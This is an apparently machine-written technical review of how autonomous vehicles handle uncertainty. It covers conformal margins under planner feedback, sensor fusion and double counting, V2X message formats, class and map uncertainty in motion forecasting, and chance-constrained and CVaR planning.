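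If engineers know only a limit on how much conditions have changed since calibration, they can widen the margin to cover the worst case within that limit, as *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes. If they know what has changed, they can reweight the old cases. Suppose fog makes up 10% of the calibration data but 50% of the driving in a new city. Each foggy case gets a weight of 5 and each clear case a weight of 0.56. This works only if fog affects the errors in the same way in both places. The right weights are hard to calculate for camera images, which can differ in thousands of ways, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited use of such methods in practice to this difficulty.

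### When the planner changes the data

Using an error margin can change how people move around a car and make the margin invalid, even on the same street in the same weather. Suppose engineers collect calibration data with a cautious planner that gives pedestrians plenty of room. People walk straight on, the forecasts are accurate, and the margin taken from the ranked errors is small. When the planner uses this margin, the car passes closer, and people step aside or hurry, so their movements no longer match the forecasts. Many planning methods assume this doesn't happen. Yang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note that it is common in robot planning.

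Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a predictor that ignores her reaction. Standard split conformal prediction, calibrated without the interaction, gave a margin of about 0.54 m, and its coverage fell to nearly zero against a target of 90%. Recalibrating after each change of plan still left coverage near zero in the early rounds, because each new margin was based on the pedestrian's response to the previous plan. Coverage recovered only when the margin stabilized.

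The simulation is an extreme case because the predictor was wrong by design about the pedestrian's reaction. A range can also fail without a collision, and this pedestrian always moved away from the car.

Binny and Dixit found that the ranges can miss more or less often than allowed. In simulations with two vehicles, ranges from a single calibration missed only 0.3% of the time when 15% was allowed, and the vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes deadlocked. With three vehicles, all using such ranges, the miss rate was 40.4% when 10% was allowed. Adding a safety factor is therefore not enough to correct for feedback, because it would make the deadlocks worse in the two-vehicle case.

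Their remedy is to spread the calibration over several rounds. In each round, the vehicle drives with the current margins, and they calculate new margins from the resulting data and move most of the way towards them. They used the same total of 1,000 calibration runs and retrained the predictor in each round. With two vehicles, the miss rate rose from 0.3% to 4.1%, still well within the allowed 15%, and with three it fell from 40.4% to 7.1%. The share of successful trips rose to 97% in both cases, from 90.5% with two vehicles and 88.5% with three. Without retraining, the miss rate for three vehicles was 11%, slightly over the limit, and the margins began to drift again if the rounds continued. The method's guarantee applies only once the margins have settled, so the vehicle has to drive with unproven margins until then.

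Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for a guarantee in every round. They start with a margin wide enough to be safe and limit how quickly it can shrink. Let r be the current margin and q the ranked error measured while the car uses it. Let κ be the most that people's errors can grow for each metre by which the margin changes. The next margin r′ must cover the measured error plus any growth that the change itself might cause:

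r′ = q + κ |r′ − r|

If q is smaller than r, the solution is r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ). For example, if r is 2 m, q is 0.8 m and κ is 0.25, the next margin r′ is 1.04 m. The 0.24 m added to q allows for the pedestrian's reaction to a car that now passes 0.96 m closer. In the simulation, the margin settled at about 0.78 m and coverage was at the 90% target.

The weak point is κ, which depends on how strongly people react to a car, and nobody knows a firm upper limit for that on a real street. The researchers can estimate it from data, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is. Their proof that the margins settle also requires κ to be below one third, while their second experiment, with drones, used 0.6. The drones' margins still shrank from 8 m to about 1 m, with coverage above 90%. Every method in that experiment avoided collisions, even those that ignored feedback, because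 the other drones had learned to keep clear. Each round of the car simulation took 1,000 runs, which is a lot of encounters to collect on a real road for every change to a planner.

Huang and colleagues replace those encounters with simulated ones. Their robot makes a plan with no margin, simulates how the crowd would react, calculates margins from the simulated errors, and plans again. It repeats this several times before it moves, so it never tries the early plans around real people. The guarantee holds for the simulated crowd, and its usefulness on the street depends on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones.

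Stronger reactions also require more data, whatever the method. Mahrous and Di Pietro use L to measure how far a change in the predictor can shift the data, and show that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)². A task that takes 199 cases without feedback would take about 800 if L is 0.5 and about 20,000 if L is 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee its coverage in every possible environment unless its ranges include every possible outcome. This is a worst-case result illustrated with examples from lending, so a particular junction may be much easier.

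### Updating the margin during use

Adaptive methods adjust the margin as the true outcomes come in. Gibbs and Candès introduced the basic version, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. It keeps the target error rate d but calculates the margin from a working rate dₜ, which it updates after each forecast:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + λ(d − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size. With d at 0.1 and λ at 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next range. Each success raises the rate by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

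The method guarantees that the long-run share of misses approaches d. As *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) explains, this requires no statistical assumption about the errors, so the guarantee holds even if the planner's own behaviour caused them to grow. Once the working rate reaches zero, the range includes every possible value and cannot miss, so the rate never falls below −λ. Adding up the updates over T forecasts shows that the share of misses exceeds d by at most (d + λ)/(λT).

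With λ at 0.05, the excess falls below one percentage point after 300 forecasts, or 30 seconds at ten forecasts a second. With λ at 0.005, this takes 2,100 forecasts, or three and a half minutes. Huang and colleagues object that a robot crossing a crowd has no time for a long warm-up, and many encounters with pedestrians last only a few seconds.

A large step can make the range too wide to use. With λ at 0.05, three misses in a row take the working rate from 0.1 to below zero. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) specifies that the range then includes every possible position, so the planner can find no safe path. With λ at 0.005, it would take 23 misses in a row, or more than two seconds, to reach that point. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the choice as one between fast adaptation and stability.

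*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists four later methods that address the choice of step size.

| Method | How it adapts | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | Changes the working error rate by a fixed step | The step size |
| AgACI and DtACI | Run several step sizes at once and favour those that have recently done well | The list of step sizes |
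| SF-OGD | Changes the margin itself, by steps that depend on the size of earlier changes | An overall scale |
| SAOCP | Keeps starting new copies of the updater, so that some rely only on recent data | How long each copy lasts |

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) uses DtACI in a robot that moves through crowds, with a separate set of estimators for each pedestrian and each future step. This lets the margin grow for a pedestrian who moves erratically without widening it for the others.

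None of these methods guarantees that a particular trajectory will stay inside its range. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) points out that the basic version's coverage is asymptotic and does not apply to all time steps at once. A car's predicted ranges could contain a pedestrian's position for nine seconds, miss it for the one second when the pedestrian swerves in front of the car, and still meet a 90% target.

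*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that the updates also arrive late, because the method has to observe the outcome first. The error of a three-second forecast is known only three seconds later. By then, a car that makes ten forecasts a second has made 30 more without adjusting its margin for that error, and at 15 m/s it has travelled 45 metres.

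## Carrying uncertainty into tracking and motion prediction

A car usually has several estimates of where a pedestrian is. Its camera, lidar and radar may each detect her several times a second, and nearby cars may send their own estimates by radio. The car has to combine these into one position and one standard deviation before it forecasts where she will go. If the combined standard deviation is too small, the forecast will also be too narrow.

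For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances v₁ and v₂, the usual rule weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

x = (x₁/v₁ + x₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

v = 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

If a camera places a person at 31 metres with a variance of 4 m², and a lidar places her at 30 metres with a variance of 1 m², the combined estimate is 30.2 metres with a variance of 0.8 m², which is slightly more precise than the lidar alone.

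A *Kalman filter*, the standard tool for tracking, applies the same rule over time. It moves the previous estimate forward, which increases its uncertainty, and then combines it with the new reading. In the earlier calculation, the pedestrian's position had a standard deviation of 0.58 m after one second. A new reading with a standard deviation of 0.5 m would reduce that to 0.38 m.

### Counting the same evidence twice

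The rule is correct only if the two errors are independent. For two readings that each have a variance of 1, it gives a combined variance of 0.5. If the second reading is a copy of the first, it adds no information and the true variance is still 1. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of the two readings has a variance of (1 + ρ)/2, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.75.

If the system counts the same reading twice, its stated 95% range contains the true position only 83% of the time. If it counts the reading ten times, the figure falls to 46%.

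Engineers can easily avoid exact copies inside one car, but not shared errors. Glare in an image affects both networks that analyse it, and a misaligned camera shifts every frame in the same direction. Suppose the child stands still at 30 m, and a network repeats the ensemble's error by placing her at 42.5 m in 20 frames, with a stated standard deviation of 1.5 m each time. A filter that assumes she is stationary and the errors are independent reduces the standard deviation to about 0.3 m, but its estimate is still 12.5 m off.

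Copies are harder to spot when several cars share data. For example, car A broadcasts a pedestrian's position, car B merges it into its own track, and car A later receives B's track and treats it as independent evidence. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* describes a system in which each sensor first produces its own list of tracks, each with a state vector and a covariance matrix. That matrix doesn't show how the track's errors vary with those in another car's track, which the fusion rule would need.

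*Covariance intersection*, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, is a cautious remedy that works without this information. It combines two covariance matrices P₁ and P₂ as follows:

P⁻¹ = w P₁⁻¹ + (1 − w) P₂⁻¹

x = P (w P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − w) P₂⁻¹ x₂)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that makes P smallest. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the two inverses, while the ordinary rule adds them. For two readings that each have a variance of 1, P is 1 for any w. If neither input covariance understates the actual error, P doesn't either, however the two errors are correlated.

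With a single quantity, covariance intersection keeps the better reading. It is more useful when two estimates are precise in different directions. Suppose two cars approach a junction at right angles, and each locates a pedestrian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m across its line of sight and 2 m along it. The ordinary rule, which assumes independent errors, gives a combined standard deviation of 0.49 m in both directions. Covariance intersection gives 0.69 m, which is about 40% too wide if the errors are independent.

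A reasonable compromise is to use the ordinary rule for sensors whose errors engineers have found to be independent, and covariance intersection for the rest. But neither method can correct an input that is wrong by more than its stated error, so both would still get the child's position wrong.

### What vehicles transmit about their uncertainty

How well a receiver can combine estimates depends on what the sender includes. ISO 23150 is the international standard for the interface between a car's sensors and the unit that fuses their data. For messages between vehicles, *Collective Perception Service* (2023), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines a format that cars and roadside units can use to broadcast the objects they detect. The format has fields for most of the uncertainties that a predictor needs.

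| Uncertainty | What the message can contain | When the sender includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and other parts of the state | A 95% confidence value for each | Always, for each part it sends |
| How these errors vary together | Up to four correlation matrices | Optional |
| Class | One or more classes, each with a confidence | Optional |
| Existence | A quality score from 0 to 15 | Optional |
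| Which sensors detected the object | A list of sensors | Optional |
| What the sender can see | Regions with a detection confidence | When they differ from its stated capability |

If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence value is 1.96 times the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.5 m is reported as 0.98 m. The receiver has to divide the reported value by 1.96 before it uses the fusion rule. Otherwise, it gives the report only about a quarter of its proper weight.

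ETSI defines the confidence value as closeness to the true value, so it should include systematic error. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of carmakers and suppliers, explains in its *Technical Report on CPM Object Quality* (2021) that a covariance matrix measures the scatter of readings but not their bias. A sender that takes its confidence value straight from a Kalman filter therefore leaves out systematic errors, such as those caused by a misaligned camera.

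Correlations take up space in the message. The consortium counted ten values for the covariance matrix of an object with two position and two speed components, and the same count for ETSI's full state of 13 components is 91. Guenther's draft of the format codes each correlation as a whole number from −100 to 100, with 0 for "not correlated or unavailable", so a receiver cannot distinguish a measured zero from a missing value. If it treats a missing correlation as zero, its forecast may be too narrow, as in the hand calculation.

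ETSI's existence score is a weighted average of three ratings, not a probability. The ratings, each from 0 to 15, are for the detector's recent confidence, its recent success in detecting the object, and the time since it first detected the object. The age rating rises by one every 100 milliseconds. With equal weights, a pedestrian whom the detector has just found with a confidence of 0.9 scores 9. If only the age rating changes, she scores 14 after 1.5 seconds. Persistence is good evidence that an object is real, but the score is lowest when someone has just stepped out from behind a van. Under ETSI's inclusion rules, the sender includes only objects that score above a threshold, so the threshold has to be low enough to include new pedestrians.

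The regions help a receiver account for hidden road users, who never appear in a list of objects. The receiver can draw lines from the sender's sensor past the edges of each reported object and treat the area behind the object as unseen. The sender can also report its detection confidence for a region.

The format does not prevent double counting. A sender may build its messages from a local map database, which may include data received from other cars. The format has sensor types for aggregated data, but the list that links an object to its sensors is optional. When a car changes its identifier to protect privacy, ETSI also requires it to give every object a new random number and report it as newly detected. A receiver therefore can't always recognise a source it has already counted, which is a good reason to use covariance intersection for received tracks.

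The required accuracy also depends on the use. *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025), from the vehicle standards body SAE, groups the features that shared perception can support according to the type and accuracy of the data. A report accurate enough to warn a driver may not be accurate enough for automatic braking.

### An object that may be a bicycle or a pedestrian

Suppose the fused track belongs to an object that is 60% likely to be a bicycle and 40% likely to be a pedestrian. Over the next three seconds, a bicycle would stay in its lane, with a sideways movement of 0 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A pedestrian would walk 4.2 m across the road, with a standard deviation of 0.9 m. The average sideways movement is 0.4 × 4.2 = 1.68 m, and the variance of the mixture is

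0.6 × 0.5² + 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.4 × 4.2² = 0.15 + 0.32 + 4.23 ≈ 4.71 m²

This gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 m. The last term, which comes from not knowing the class, makes up 90% of the variance.

If the software chooses "bicycle" before it makes the forecast, the standard deviation is 0.5 m and the forecast omits the crossing path, as happened in Tempe. The chance of a sideways movement of more than 3 m then appears to be about one in a billion, compared with 36% in the mixture.

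The predictor should also keep the two paths separate, because their combined mean and standard deviation can mislead a planner. A single bell curve with a mean of 1.68 m and a standard deviation of 2.2 m puts an 18% chance on a movement within half a metre of 1.68 m. In the mixture that chance is 1%, because a bicycle would be well to one side of that point and a pedestrian well to the other.

### Giving the predictor class probabilities

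A predictor can do this calculation directly by making a forecast for each class and weighting it by the class probability. Alternatively, engineers can add the probabilities to the network's input and let it learn how they affect movement. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches. Its predictor, HAICU, receives each object's position, velocity, acceleration and full list of class probabilities at every time step. HAICU uses the same network and the same simple motion model for all classes, because a model of how cars steer could not represent a pedestrian stepping sideways.

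They first looked at a large Lyft driving dataset. The most likely class changed during tracking for 2.1% of objects, and 14,500 objects switched between two known classes. In one case, in the middle of a junction, the perception software labelled a nearby car as a pedestrian. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3% of the switches, so most were not brief changes that smoothing could remove.

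Lyft's class probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, even for objects that switched class. Ivanovic and colleagues therefore also collected 1,637 ten-second scenes in Tokyo, where the class probabilities were less certain. The table gives the average error, in metres, at the end of a three-second forecast.

| Predictor | Lyft | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, an earlier predictor that uses only the likeliest class | 1.05 | 1.52 |
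| A separate forecast for each class, weighted by probability | 0.99 | 1.64 |
| HAICU's network with only the likeliest class | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| HAICU with all class probabilities | 0.94 | 1.35 |

On the Lyft data, the full probabilities made almost no difference because they contained little more information than the label. On the Tokyo data, they reduced the error from 1.41 to 1.35 m, each with a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04 m. The gain was clearer in the negative log-likelihood, which depends on the whole forecast. Even in Tokyo, most of HAICU's advantage over Trajectron++ came from the shared network rather than the class probabilities.

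The separate forecasts did worst of these four in Tokyo. Ivanovic and colleagues suggest that, when the class was uncertain, training fitted the outputs for different classes to the same path, which made them less distinct. The hand calculation avoids this problem because it starts with good forecasts for both classes.

The Tokyo probabilities also seem to have been too spread out across classes. Their average entropy for cars was 1.10 nats, about the same as for equal probabilities for three classes, but the classifier was right 96.8% of the time on separate data from the same region. A calibrated classifier with that accuracy would have an average entropy of at most about 0.2 nats. HAICU can still benefit from miscalibrated probabilities because it learns what this classifier's outputs mean, but an engineer who later replaces or recalibrates the classifier may have to retrain HAICU too.

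HAICU's forecasts spread out when the researchers set all the classes to be equally likely. When they labelled every object a pedestrian with certainty, its forecast speeds for cars dropped to walking pace. An engineer can use the same test to check whether a predictor uses its class input.

### Giving the predictor position errors

A predictor can also take the tracker's covariance matrix as input, but its forecasts may still not reflect that uncertainty. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* that adding the matrix did not change the spread of the forecasts. They attribute this to the training loss. The likelihood of a single known path is highest when the forecast is an infinitely narrow spike on the true position, so training favours narrow forecasts.

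That explanation is incomplete. If the network cannot predict paths exactly, its loss over many of them is lowest when the predicted spread matches the actual error, as with the Gaussian loss for distances. A spike lowers the loss only when the network can nearly reproduce its training paths. The overconfidence on new data may therefore be partly due to overfitting.

To fix this, they add a term to the loss that penalises the distance between the forecast distribution and a bell curve centred on the true future position, with a width taken from the tracker's covariance. They tested it on nuScenes with inputs from a real lidar detector and tracker. The table gives the share of vehicles whose true position after three seconds fell within one, two and three standard deviations of the forecast. For a calibrated forecast in two dimensions, these shares are 39%, 86% and 99%.

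| Training loss | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 | Average error at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only (Trajectron++) | 4% | 15% | 21% | 3.66 m |
| Likelihood and distance term | 36% | 55% | 67% | 3.09 m |
| Distance term only | 66% | 87% | 95% | 3.13 m |

The improvement over Trajectron++ is large, but a region that should contain 99% of vehicles still missed a third of them. Training on the distance term alone gave much better coverage of the outer regions and almost the same average error. However, the negative log-likelihood was far worse, at 3.07 compared with 0.57. The forecasts also spread into other lanes and across pavements, so a planner that used them might never find a clear path.

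The distance term also has a weakness in principle, because the tracker's covariance describes how accurately the car can measure another vehicle's position, not how unpredictable that vehicle's driver is. There is no reason to expect it to give the right width for a forecast three seconds ahead. An engineer could correct the remaining errors on average by applying conformal margins to the finished forecasts.

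### Uncertain maps

Forecasts also depend on where the lanes are. Detailed maps are expensive to make and keep up to date, so some systems estimate the lane lines and road edges from camera images while driving. A parked lorry can hide a kerb, and a predictor that treats the estimated kerb position as certain may forecast that a car will drive off the road.

Gu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, modified four mapping networks to output a spread as well as a position for each point on a map line. They used a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, because training with a bell curve was unstable. The spread was larger for hidden and distant parts of the map, and for pedestrian crossings at night. They passed the positions, spreads and class probabilities to two predictors, HiVT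 and DenseTNT, which forecast three seconds ahead on nuScenes.

The largest gain was a 15% fall in HiVT's miss rate, from 9.8% to 8.3%, with the mapping network MapTR. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best of six forecast paths ends more than 2 metres from the true position. The average distance between the best path and the true one fell by only 4%, or 1.6 centimetres. Both scores are lenient in the same way as the coverage that Shu and colleagues measured.

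Gu and colleagues also found that, in the best case, DenseTNT needed half as many passes through the training data when it received the map uncertainty. But its forecasts sometimes got worse. Its miss rate rose from 15.2% to 15.9% with MapTRv2-Centerline, a mapping network that also outputs the centre of each lane. Outputting uncertainty can also make the map itself less accurate. The average precision of StreamMapNet, which combines images over time, fell from 0.78 to 0.70, although that of the other three networks changed little.

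A better forecast doesn't prove that the map is better. DenseTNT missed less often with estimated lane centres (15.2%) than with the true ones (19.0%). The mapping network sometimes drew several centres in one lane, which gave DenseTNT more endpoints to choose from. Gu and colleagues also did not test whether the stated spreads were calibrated, because estimated map points are hard to match to true ones.

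In a follow-up, *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied when map uncertainty helps. They compared the angle the car turned in the past two seconds with the angle it turned in the next two. In 52% of cases the two were nearly equal, so the car was going straight or holding a steady turn. In these cases, using map uncertainty slightly increased the average error of the best predicted path, from 0.3466 to 0.3490 m. When the car was about to change its path, for example by entering a bend, using map uncertainty reduced the error.

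This makes sense because a car's past motion predicts its next few seconds well until the road changes direction. But the harm in steady driving is only 2.4 millimetres, and the paper gives no margin of error. The stronger finding is that the benefit is concentrated in the other half of the cases.

Zhang and colleagues therefore run the predictor twice, with and without map uncertainty, and use a small network to weight the two forecasts. The forecast without map uncertainty got an average weight of 0.82 in steady driving and 0.37 in other driving. They also replaced the separate spreads in the two map directions with a full covariance matrix, which can represent an error that runs along a diagonal or curved kerb. With MapTR and HiVT, the whole system slowed from 17.9 to 15.1 frames per second.

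Their headline result is a 23.6% improvement over the 2024 method in DenseTNT's miss rate with MapTRv2-Centerline. But when they reran that method, it did worse than using no map uncertainty, and the improvement over that baseline is 7.5%.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction*, estimate the map's uncertainty by comparing two outputs from the same mapping network, one based on its deepest image features and the other on shallower ones. Where they disagree about a map point's position or class, the map is probably unreliable. This resembles an ensemble with two members, so each estimate is rough. The derivation assumes that the two outputs have independent, identically distributed parameters, which is doubtful because the outputs use different features and only one has a dropout layer.

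The table compares the three methods by percentage change in miss rate from the baseline each paper reports for the same networks without map uncertainty.

| Mapping network and predictor | 2024 method | 2024 method, rerun in 2025 | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR, HiVT | −15 | −15 | −21 | −24 |
| MapTRv2, HiVT | −14 | −15 | −26 | −21 |
| MapTRv2-Centerline, HiVT | −15 | −15 | −17 | −33 |
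| StreamMapNet, HiVT | −7 | −7 | −10 | −14 |
| MapTR, DenseTNT | −1 | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| MapTRv2, DenseTNT | −5 | +3 | −10 | +2 |
| MapTRv2-Centerline, DenseTNT | +5 | +21 | −8 | −1 |
| StreamMapNet, DenseTNT | −8 | −4 | −23 | −6 |

For HiVT, every method reduced the miss rate with every map, and the 2025 rerun closely reproduced the 2024 results. For DenseTNT, the results varied in size and direction, and in the rerun the 2024 method made three of the four combinations worse. An engineer who adds map uncertainty to a different predictor therefore has to measure the effect rather than assume a gain.

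The 2026 figures are probably somewhat too favourable. Sun and colleagues used the same comparison figures as the 2024 paper but trained HiVT with a different dropout rate, so some of the gain may come from tuning. For StreamMapNet with HiVT, they also claim a 22% lower miss rate than the 2024 method, but the miss rates they report, 0.0861 and 0.0796, differ by only 8%.

Their most useful test separates the two kinds of map error. A line might be half a metre out of place, or it might be a road edge and not a lane divider. With MapTR and DenseTNT, adding only position uncertainty raised the miss rate from 35% to 43%, while adding only class uncertainty lowered it to 34.6%. With HiVT, either kind alone reduced the miss rate from 9.8% to about 8.2%, and both together reduced it to 7.5%. For these two predictors, class uncertainty was at least as useful as position uncertainty.

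## Planning a safe motion from uncertain predictions

A planner that receives a spread of possible positions for a pedestrian still has to choose one path for the car. If the spread is a bell curve, every position has some probability, so no path can avoid them all. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) similarly notes that a car becomes excessively cautious if it guards against everything human drivers might do, even when some of their options are very unlikely. Many planners therefore use a *chance constraint*, which keeps the probability of a bad event such as a collision below a set limit.

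A common way to apply the rule is to draw a region that contains the pedestrian with a chosen probability, and to keep the car out of it. If her position error follows a circular bell curve with standard deviation σ in each direction, the chance that she is more than a distance r from her expected position is exp(−r²/2σ²). Setting this equal to the accepted risk δ gives

r = σ √(−2 ln δ)

For a standard deviation of 1 m and a risk of 5%, the radius is 2.45 m. Cutting the covariance to a quarter halves the standard deviation and therefore the radius, which becomes 1.22 m.

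The planner then adds the sizes of the car and the pedestrian to the radius. Suppose there are 4 m of free road between her expected position and a row of parked cars. The car needs 1.8 m for its own width, 0.3 m for her body, and the radius. The total is 4.55 m if the standard deviation is 1 m, so the car has to wait, but 3.32 m if the standard deviation is 0.5 m, so the car can pass.

Shah and colleagues construct this region for rectangular vehicles and elliptical errors. It is larger than necessary, because the car occupies only part of the space outside the ellipse, though they describe it as the smallest that keeps the collision probability within the limit. In the street example, a car that just clears the 2.45 m circle hits the pedestrian only if she is at least 2.45 m nearer to it than expected, which has a probability of 0.7% rather than 5%. A planner that limited the collision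 probability itself to 5% would need a margin of only 1.64 m, and could let the car pass even with the larger standard deviation.

The limit also has to cover the whole plan. Shah and colleagues apply it separately to each vehicle at each of ten future steps. If every step carries a 5% risk, the total for one vehicle could be as high as 50%, though it is usually lower because a vehicle that is in the way at one step is often still there at the next. Keeping the total to 5% by allowing 0.5% per step raises the radius from 2.45 m to 3.26 m. Yang and colleagues show how to divide the risk among obstacles as well. With 40 obstacles and 30 steps, as in their simulations, the risk allowed for each obstacle at each step would be 1 in 24,000, and the radius would be 4.49 m.

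A 5% chance of hitting a pedestrian is too high for a real street. Lowering the limit to one in a million increases the margin from 1.64 m to 4.75 m, and the larger margin is correct only if the errors still follow the bell curve nearly five standard deviations out. Conformal ranges don't need that assumption, but they need about a million calibration cases for this limit.

### What a wider margin costs

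Yang and colleagues prove that widening the margins can never reduce a robot's minimum travel time, because any path that respects the wider margins also respects the narrower ones. In their simulations, a robot crossed a space with 40 moving obstacles, using either an accurate but slow predictor or a fast but rough one with wider margins. When each control cycle allowed 60 milliseconds for prediction, successful runs averaged 170 steps with the accurate predictor and 195 with the rough one.

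The wider margins didn't make the robot more successful either. It reached its goal without a collision in 97.4% of runs with the accurate predictor and 95.8% with the rough one, partly because the wider margins sometimes left the robot stuck with no permitted path. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) addresses this by letting the planner exceed the risk limit with a penalty, up to a fixed cap. The planner can then often find a path where a strict limit would leave none, and engineers can record how much extra risk it took.

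### Limiting the harm in the worst cases

A limit on the probability of collision treats a light bump and a fatal crash as the same event. Suppose a car has two ways to pass a bus stop. If it passes slowly, close to the kerb, it has a 6% chance of touching someone at 5 km/h. If it drives past at normal speed, it has a 4% chance of hitting someone at 50 km/h. A chance constraint of 5% rejects the first plan and accepts the second.

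*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For the slow plan, all of those cases are contacts at 5 km/h, so the average impact speed is 5 km/h. For the fast plan, four fifths of them are collisions at 50 km/h and the rest are harmless, so the average is 40 km/h. Limiting this average to 10 km/h would allow the slow plan but rule out the fast one.

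Planners often apply CVaR to the clearance between the car and other road users instead of the impact speed. *DiffCVaR* (2026) notes that meeting the CVaR limit then also guarantees the matching chance constraint. If the average clearance in the worst 5% of futures is at least zero, the largest clearance among them must be at least zero, and the other 95% of futures have at least that much clearance.

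When the clearance follows a bell curve, a CVaR constraint adds little to a chance constraint. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) gives the CVaR of the clearance as its mean minus κ standard deviations, where κ is 2.06 for the worst 5%. The mean clearance must therefore be at least 2.06 standard deviations, compared with 1.64 for a 5% chance constraint, which lowers the maximum collision probability from 5% to 2%. An engineer could get the same result by setting the chance constraint to 2%. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) likewise warns that a 5% setting does not mean that the system runs at 5% risk. The choice between the two constraints matters more when the forecast includes a rare but very different outcome, such as a parked van suddenly pulling out.

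Planners can estimate CVaR from sampled futures. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates the samples with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into plausible trajectories, and limits the CVaR over all of them. This works for forecasts of any shape, but it needs enough samples. With 20 samples, the worst 5% is a single sample, and a manoeuvre with a probability of 2% is missing from all 20 about two thirds of the time.

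Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, compared the clearance a planner estimated with the actual clearance. They included the planner's choice of path in the test, which is important because a planner that compares many paths tends to choose one whose clearance it has overestimated. They used the errors to calculate a conformal correction to subtract from each new estimate, with a target coverage of 90%.

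On 300 driving sessions from nuPlan, the correction was 1.43 m when the expected clearance came from a single forecast. It was 0.03 m when the expected clearance came from the CVaR of sampled forecasts, because that estimate was already cautious. Using CVaR also made the guarantee more useful, raising the share of paths with a guaranteed clearance of at least zero from 68.7% to 87.3%. The correction made the guarantee valid for all the estimates tested, with coverage between 93.3% and 96.7%. The accepted error rate of 10% applies to all sessions together, so up to 11.5% of the paths with a non-negative guarantee could fail.

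### One planner, two predictors

Shah and colleagues tested how much forecast quality affects a chance-constrained planner. They trained two predictors on the Tokyo data, HAICU, which takes class probabilities as input, and Trajectron++, which does not, and connected each to the same planner. A third predictor assumed that everyone keeps their current velocity, with a fixed standard deviation of 0.14 m, which gives a 95% radius of only 0.35 m.

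The planner plans ten steps ahead, carries out the first, and plans again. It makes a separate plan for each way the traffic might develop, but all the plans must begin with the same action, because the car has to act before it is clear how the traffic will develop. The tests ran in closed loop in nuPlan's simulator, meaning the simulated car followed its own plans and the other vehicles reacted to it, so a mistake could affect everything that came after it.

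| | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, 3-second plans | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Overall score, 8-second plans | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Progress relative to a human driver, 8 s | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision, 8 s | 2.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.7 s |
| Average position error, best of five forecasts, 8 s | 5.7 m | 4.7 m | 3.9 m |
| Negative log-likelihood, 8 s | 1.95 | 3.29 | 1,720 |
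| Calibration error, 8 s | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

HAICU had the largest position errors of the three, but the car drove best with it. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for this kind of planner, the quality of the whole forecast distribution matters more than the accuracy of the predicted positions. They measure that quality by negative log-likelihood and entropy.

The figures only partly support this. The constant-velocity baseline had by far the worst negative log-likelihood, yet its driving score was higher than that of Trajectron++ at both horizons. HAICU's calibration error was the same as that of Trajectron++ at 8 seconds, and at 3 seconds it was the highest of the three, at 0.19 compared with 0.08 for the baseline. No measure of forecast quality in the table ranks all three predictors in the order of their driving scores by a clear margin.

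HAICU's lead of 0.07 over the baseline may also be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of 0.04. Its lead of 0.24 over Trajectron++ is too large to be due to chance.

The experiment also can't show that passing class uncertainty forward improves driving, because nuPlan contains no class probabilities. HAICU therefore ran without the input that distinguishes it from Trajectron++. Shah and colleagues suggest training a perception system on nuPlan to supply the probabilities, which would allow a direct test.

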